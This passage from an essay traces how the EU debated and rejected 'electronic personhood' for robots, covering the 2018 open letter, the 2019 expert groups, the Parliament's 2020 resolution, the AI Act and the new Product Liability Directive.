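Delvaux answered in a press release on 13 April 2018. According to Hansens, she said the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She thought the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She herself preferred the risk management approach.

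Delvaux was right about the wording, since the European Parliament (2017) had only asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the idea along with others. Nevejans overstated this by telling potential signatories that the resolution proposed adopting it. The signatories also ignored paragraph 56, which places responsibility on a human for now.

The complaint about partial reading is less convincing. Nevejans had analysed the draft almost paragraph by paragraph. It was also reasonable to warn the Commission against an option that the Parliament had asked it to consider, even before the study was finished.

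Delvaux, the politician most closely associated with electronic persons, had always been lukewarm about the idea. In an interview published by EU Reporter before the letter appeared, she said that a limited "e-personality" was "not for tomorrow". A few days after her press release, she told Leaders League that the status would be a way to raise a fund for victims of accidents in which nobody could be held liable because of the robot's autonomy. She attributed the proposal to several experts, including Bensoussan and Bertolini, although Bertolini had only called it open for discussion in some cases. In April 2018 she still preferred risk management, together with mandatory insurance.

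### Did manufacturers want to escape responsibility?

In the same interview, Delvaux acknowledged one criticism from consumer associations and experts, that companies might no longer be accountable for their products and might take bigger risks. She didn't try to rebut it. Sharkey went further and accused manufacturers of seeking personhood for robots to escape responsibility for what their machines did.

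Electronic personhood could make it profitable for a manufacturer to leave out safety features, as an invented example shows. A manufacturer sells 10,000 care robots and could fit each with a better grip sensor for 200 euros, or 2 million euros in total. The sensors would prevent ten accidents that each cause 500,000 euros of damage. If the manufacturer must pay for all the damage, it saves 5 million euros by spending 2 million, so it fits the sensors. Now suppose each robot is an electronic person with 100,000 euros from the manufacturer, victims can claim nothing more, and unspent money goes back to the manufacturer. The ten accidents then cost the manufacturer only 1 million euros, so it saves money by leaving the sensors out, and the victims bear the other 4 million.

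Darling had the same problem in mind when she told Gizmodo that electronic personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". But the problem comes from limiting what victims can claim, and the EU could do that without making robots persons, as paragraph 59(c) had already suggested. Nor would making a robot a person weaken the manufacturer's incentive if the manufacturer still had to pay whatever the robot could not.

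Sharkey's claim about motive is harder to establish. Politico reported in April 2018 that supporters of electronic personality included some manufacturers and their affiliates, so the claim had some basis. But EUnited Robotics had called the status unnecessary, and VDMA had thought it might be 50 years away. Neither body asked for a liability shield, though they represented many of the companies that would have gained from one.

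Trade bodies may still have wanted to limit what their members paid. They had also opposed compulsory insurance and the register. Under the existing product liability rules, a victim had to prove a defect, so a manufacturer that wanted to pay as little as possible might well have preferred those rules to a new status that came with a fund, a register and a fee for each robot. Sharkey could therefore have been right that some companies wanted to avoid liability, but electronic persons were not the obvious way for the industry to do it.

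In *Réflexions sur la personne robot* (Planète Robots, 2018), Bensoussan wrote that the purpose of legal personality for robots was neither to make machines the equals of humans nor to release manufacturers from their responsibilities. He argued that the law should give robots a category that matched their abilities, citing programs that could beat a Go champion or diagnose certain cancers. Those abilities are irrelevant to who should pay when a robot injures someone, and he did not name a rule that would keep the manufacturer liable once the robot's own money ran out.

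## Did EU law adopt electronic personhood?

The EU has never made a robot or an AI system a legal person, and the European Parliament itself rejected the idea in 2020. EU lawmakers instead placed duties on the companies that make and use AI, and made it easier for victims to claim compensation from manufacturers. A victim may still receive nothing if the robot was not defective and nobody was careless.

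### The Commission's first replies

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, gave the Commission's first answer in the European Parliament debate on 15 February 2017, the day before the vote. He listed EU laws that already applied to robots, including those on machinery, product safety and data protection. He accepted that complex digital technology made it hard to tell who was liable, and said that the Commission was already evaluating the Product Liability Directive and consulting on autonomous systems. A summary of the debate includes no comment from him on electronic persons.

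Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who had written the Industry Committee's opinion, objected to both strict liability and electronic personality. She thought people could not be active, empowered users of robots if the law shifted all responsibility onto manufacturers or the robots themselves. Most critics of electronic personality had the opposite worry, that it would relieve manufacturers of too much responsibility.

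The Commission replied in writing in May. According to National Law Review, it promised initiatives on product liability and safety, and on certification and insurance for autonomous cars. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Europeans Express Positive Views on AI and Robotics* reported that the Commission agreed there was a "need for legal certainty as to the allocation of liability", but the Commission did not yet propose any legislation.

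### The 2017 public consultation

The Parliament also consulted the public. According to McCarthy Tétrault, 90 per cent of the 298 responses favoured public regulation of robotics and AI, and 6 per cent opposed it. But *Cost of non-Europe in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Martens and Garrez, 2019), a study for the Parliament's research service, noted that around 60 per cent of respondents opposed a specific legal status for robots.

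People chose whether to respond, so these figures reveal little about European opinion in general. The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. In *Response to the European Parliament's Public Consultation*, New complained on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that the questions seemed designed to produce support for a policy based on fear. If so, their design might explain the 90 per cent, and perhaps also the 60 per cent, since people who fear robots have little reason to want them made persons.

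The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, thought that European transport and insurance law already contained the principles needed to regulate robots. It rejected legal personality "at least" for the next 10 to 15 years. Paragraph 59(f) was about the long run, so the Bar Council did not rule out what the Parliament had asked about. COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, raised a concern about the clause in a separate Commission consultation on product liability.

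### The 2018 AI strategy

The European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) on 25 April, about three weeks after the open letter. The strategy contained no plan for electronic persons. According to TU Delft's *EU Communication on AI*, the Commission promised guidance on the existing product liability rules and a detailed analysis of emerging challenges. The European consumer organisation BEUC regretted in *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018) that the Commission had made no clear commitment to update the liability rules.

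The open letter probably did not change the Commission's direction, because the Commission had been looking to ordinary product liability law since February 2017.

### The expert groups of 2019

Two expert groups then advised the Commission against legal personality. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from universities, business and civil society. In its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* of June 2019, it urged lawmakers not to establish legal personality for AI systems or robots. The group thought this would be inconsistent with human agency, accountability and responsibility, and would create a significant moral hazard, where people take more risks because someone else bears the cost. For example, a manufacturer might leave out a grip sensor because its liability is limited to the robot's fund.

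The group's members included Raja Chatila, who had signed the open letter, and Eric Hilgendorf of the University of Würzburg, whose centre for robot law had helped draft the 2012 green paper. There is no record of how either argued inside the group.

The Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies gave fuller reasons in November 2019. Its members thought legal personality unnecessary because the harm "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies", in the words of CR-online's *Expert Group on Liability + New Techn., Dec 2019* (2019). For any harm that could not be attributed this way, they preferred new laws aimed at people to creating a new kind of legal person.

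The experts also examined how an electronic person would pay. As Inside Privacy noted, someone would have to give it funds. The experts thought this would amount to a cap on liability, and that victims would try to get past the cap to the people behind the robot, as creditors sometimes do with companies. If the robot instead earned its own money, lawmakers would have to decide what it could own and how it could make contracts. The experts limited their analysis to liability and took no position on whether AI might one day have a role in company law, such as on a board.

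These arguments are stronger than those in the open letter because they treat electronic personality as a way of organising money and don't depend on robots acquiring human rights. Bertolini and Episcopo still criticised the group's "radical exclusion" of electronic personhood in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The exclusion was a little hasty, since the fund limits what victims can recover only if they have no recourse against the manufacturer or owner. If they have full recourse, however, an electronic person adds little to ordinary insurance.

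In its opening analysis to the study by Martens and Garrez, the Parliament's own research service compared electronic personhood with three other options and rated it low on every test: legal feasibility, effectiveness and efficiency, proportionality, and political feasibility. It warned that manufacturers could use the new persons to avoid liability and that criminals might use them for money laundering or tax fraud. It also cited the open letter, which by then had 285 signatories, as evidence that the idea lacked political support.

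Another of its reasons was that member states, not the EU, decide who counts as a person. This obstacle is serious but not absolute, since the EU has created legal persons before, such as the European Company, a form of public company that exists in every member state. But it did so under a treaty article that requires all the governments to agree, and they would have been unlikely to agree to a proposal that most stakeholders disliked.

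### The Parliament's change of mind

By 2020 Delvaux had left the Parliament, and the German conservative Axel Voss was in charge of a new report on liability. Parliament passed *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its own summary. Paragraph 7 states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems".

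Members still had the worry that led to paragraph 59(f). They thought it could be "very difficult or even impossible" to trace harm to a particular human input or design decision, which is close to the claim that the open letter had called false. But their remedy had changed to a more developed form of the risk management approach from 2017. They argued that because harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, the law can make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable without finding out which of them made the mistake.

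The European Parliament asked for a regulation on the liability of operators, those who control a system's risks and benefit from its use, or who supply its data and continuing technical support. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be presumed at fault unless they proved that they had taken proper care. If a system had several operators, the victim could claim the full sum from any of them.

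This might have helped the man whom the care robot dropped less than he would have hoped. Members described high risk mainly as a danger to strangers, such as people on a public square, and contrasted it with surgery, where the patient has agreed to the machine's use. A care robot could fall into either category. Even for high-risk systems, the draft regulation capped compensation at 2 million euros for death or injury, although in 2017 the Parliament had opposed limiting damages for such harm merely because a robot caused it.

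The resolution begins with a long list of documents that members had taken into account, including the 2016 study Nevejans wrote for Delvaux's committee but not her open letter or anything by euRobotics. The Parliament adopted a separate resolution on intellectual property the same day. Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework* noted that this resolution also specified that AI should not have legal personality.

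### The AI Act and the withdrawn directive

The Commission did not propose the regulation the Parliament wanted. Instead, it split the subject into rules to prevent harm and rules to compensate for it.

The AI Act of 2024 contains the preventive rules. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to that oversight and monitor the system. A care home that used the bath robot would be a deployer, but a family that used it at home would not, because the Act exempts personal use.

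Authorities can fine companies that break these rules, but the Act does not entitle an injured person to compensation. In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims claim it. Victims would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the AI system to do what it did. The proposal did not include strict liability or compulsory insurance, and only required the Commission to review later whether they were needed.

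In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against a robot's operator or owner therefore still depend mainly on national law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) became law, and it addresses much of what the Parliament had complained about in 2017. It keeps the 1985 directive's liability without fault and extends the definition of a product to software, including AI. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

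The directive also covers robots that learn. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. So the manufacturer of the bath robot could not defend itself simply by showing that the robot developed its dangerous grip only after months with its user.

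The man would also find it easier to prove his case. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the robot did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. Those rules can include requirements in the AI Act, so a breach of the Act can help a victim prove a claim. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the man has to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

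He could still lose. If the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, it was not defective and the manufacturer owes him nothing. In most member states, the manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might matter a good deal for a machine that learns.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A robot sold earlier remains under the 1985 directive, even if it injures someone years later. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rules, because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. National courts would still have to interpret the old law in line with the new directive as far as possible.

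### What became of paragraph 59

| Option in paragraph 59 | Position in EU law |
|---|---|
| (a) Compulsory insurance for robots | No general duty for robots or AI |
| (b) and (d) Compensation funds | Optional: member states may use or create funds for victims of defective products who cannot recover from anyone liable |
| (c) Limited liability for those who contribute | Dropped |
| (e) Individual registration, linked to a fund | Dropped; the AI Act has a database of certain high-risk systems, but it does not cover each robot or show a fund |
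| (f) Electronic persons | Dropped |

The new directive leaves out option (c) and also bars contracts and national law from limiting a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If a member state made robots legal persons, it could not use that status to protect manufacturers from claims for defective products. It could perhaps still protect owners and operators, whose liability the directive mostly does not cover. No member state appears to have tried this, and there is no sign that any EU institution revived electronic personhood in 2025 or 2026.

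In 2017, Bertolini called electronic personhood open for discussion. In another study for the Legal Affairs Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (July 2025), he instead recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim.

### euRobotics and the later laws

euRobotics does not appear to have published a detailed position on any of these three measures. In its Vienna Statement of June 2026, euRobotics asked for regulation in proportion to risk, insurance frameworks and "streamlined liability rules", mainly to help small companies try out robots. It did not name a law that it wanted to change, or mention legal personality. Streamlined rules could mean one clear defendant for each accident, which would help victims, or fewer claims against manufacturers, which would not.

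euRobotics has also helped indirectly to implement the AI Act. It co-founded ADRA, an association for AI, data and robotics, which says it supports technical standards for the Act and helps stakeholders agree on them (ADRA, 2025). Authorities presume that providers who follow the official standards meet the matching requirements of the Act, so these standards will affect how robot makers design and test their products.
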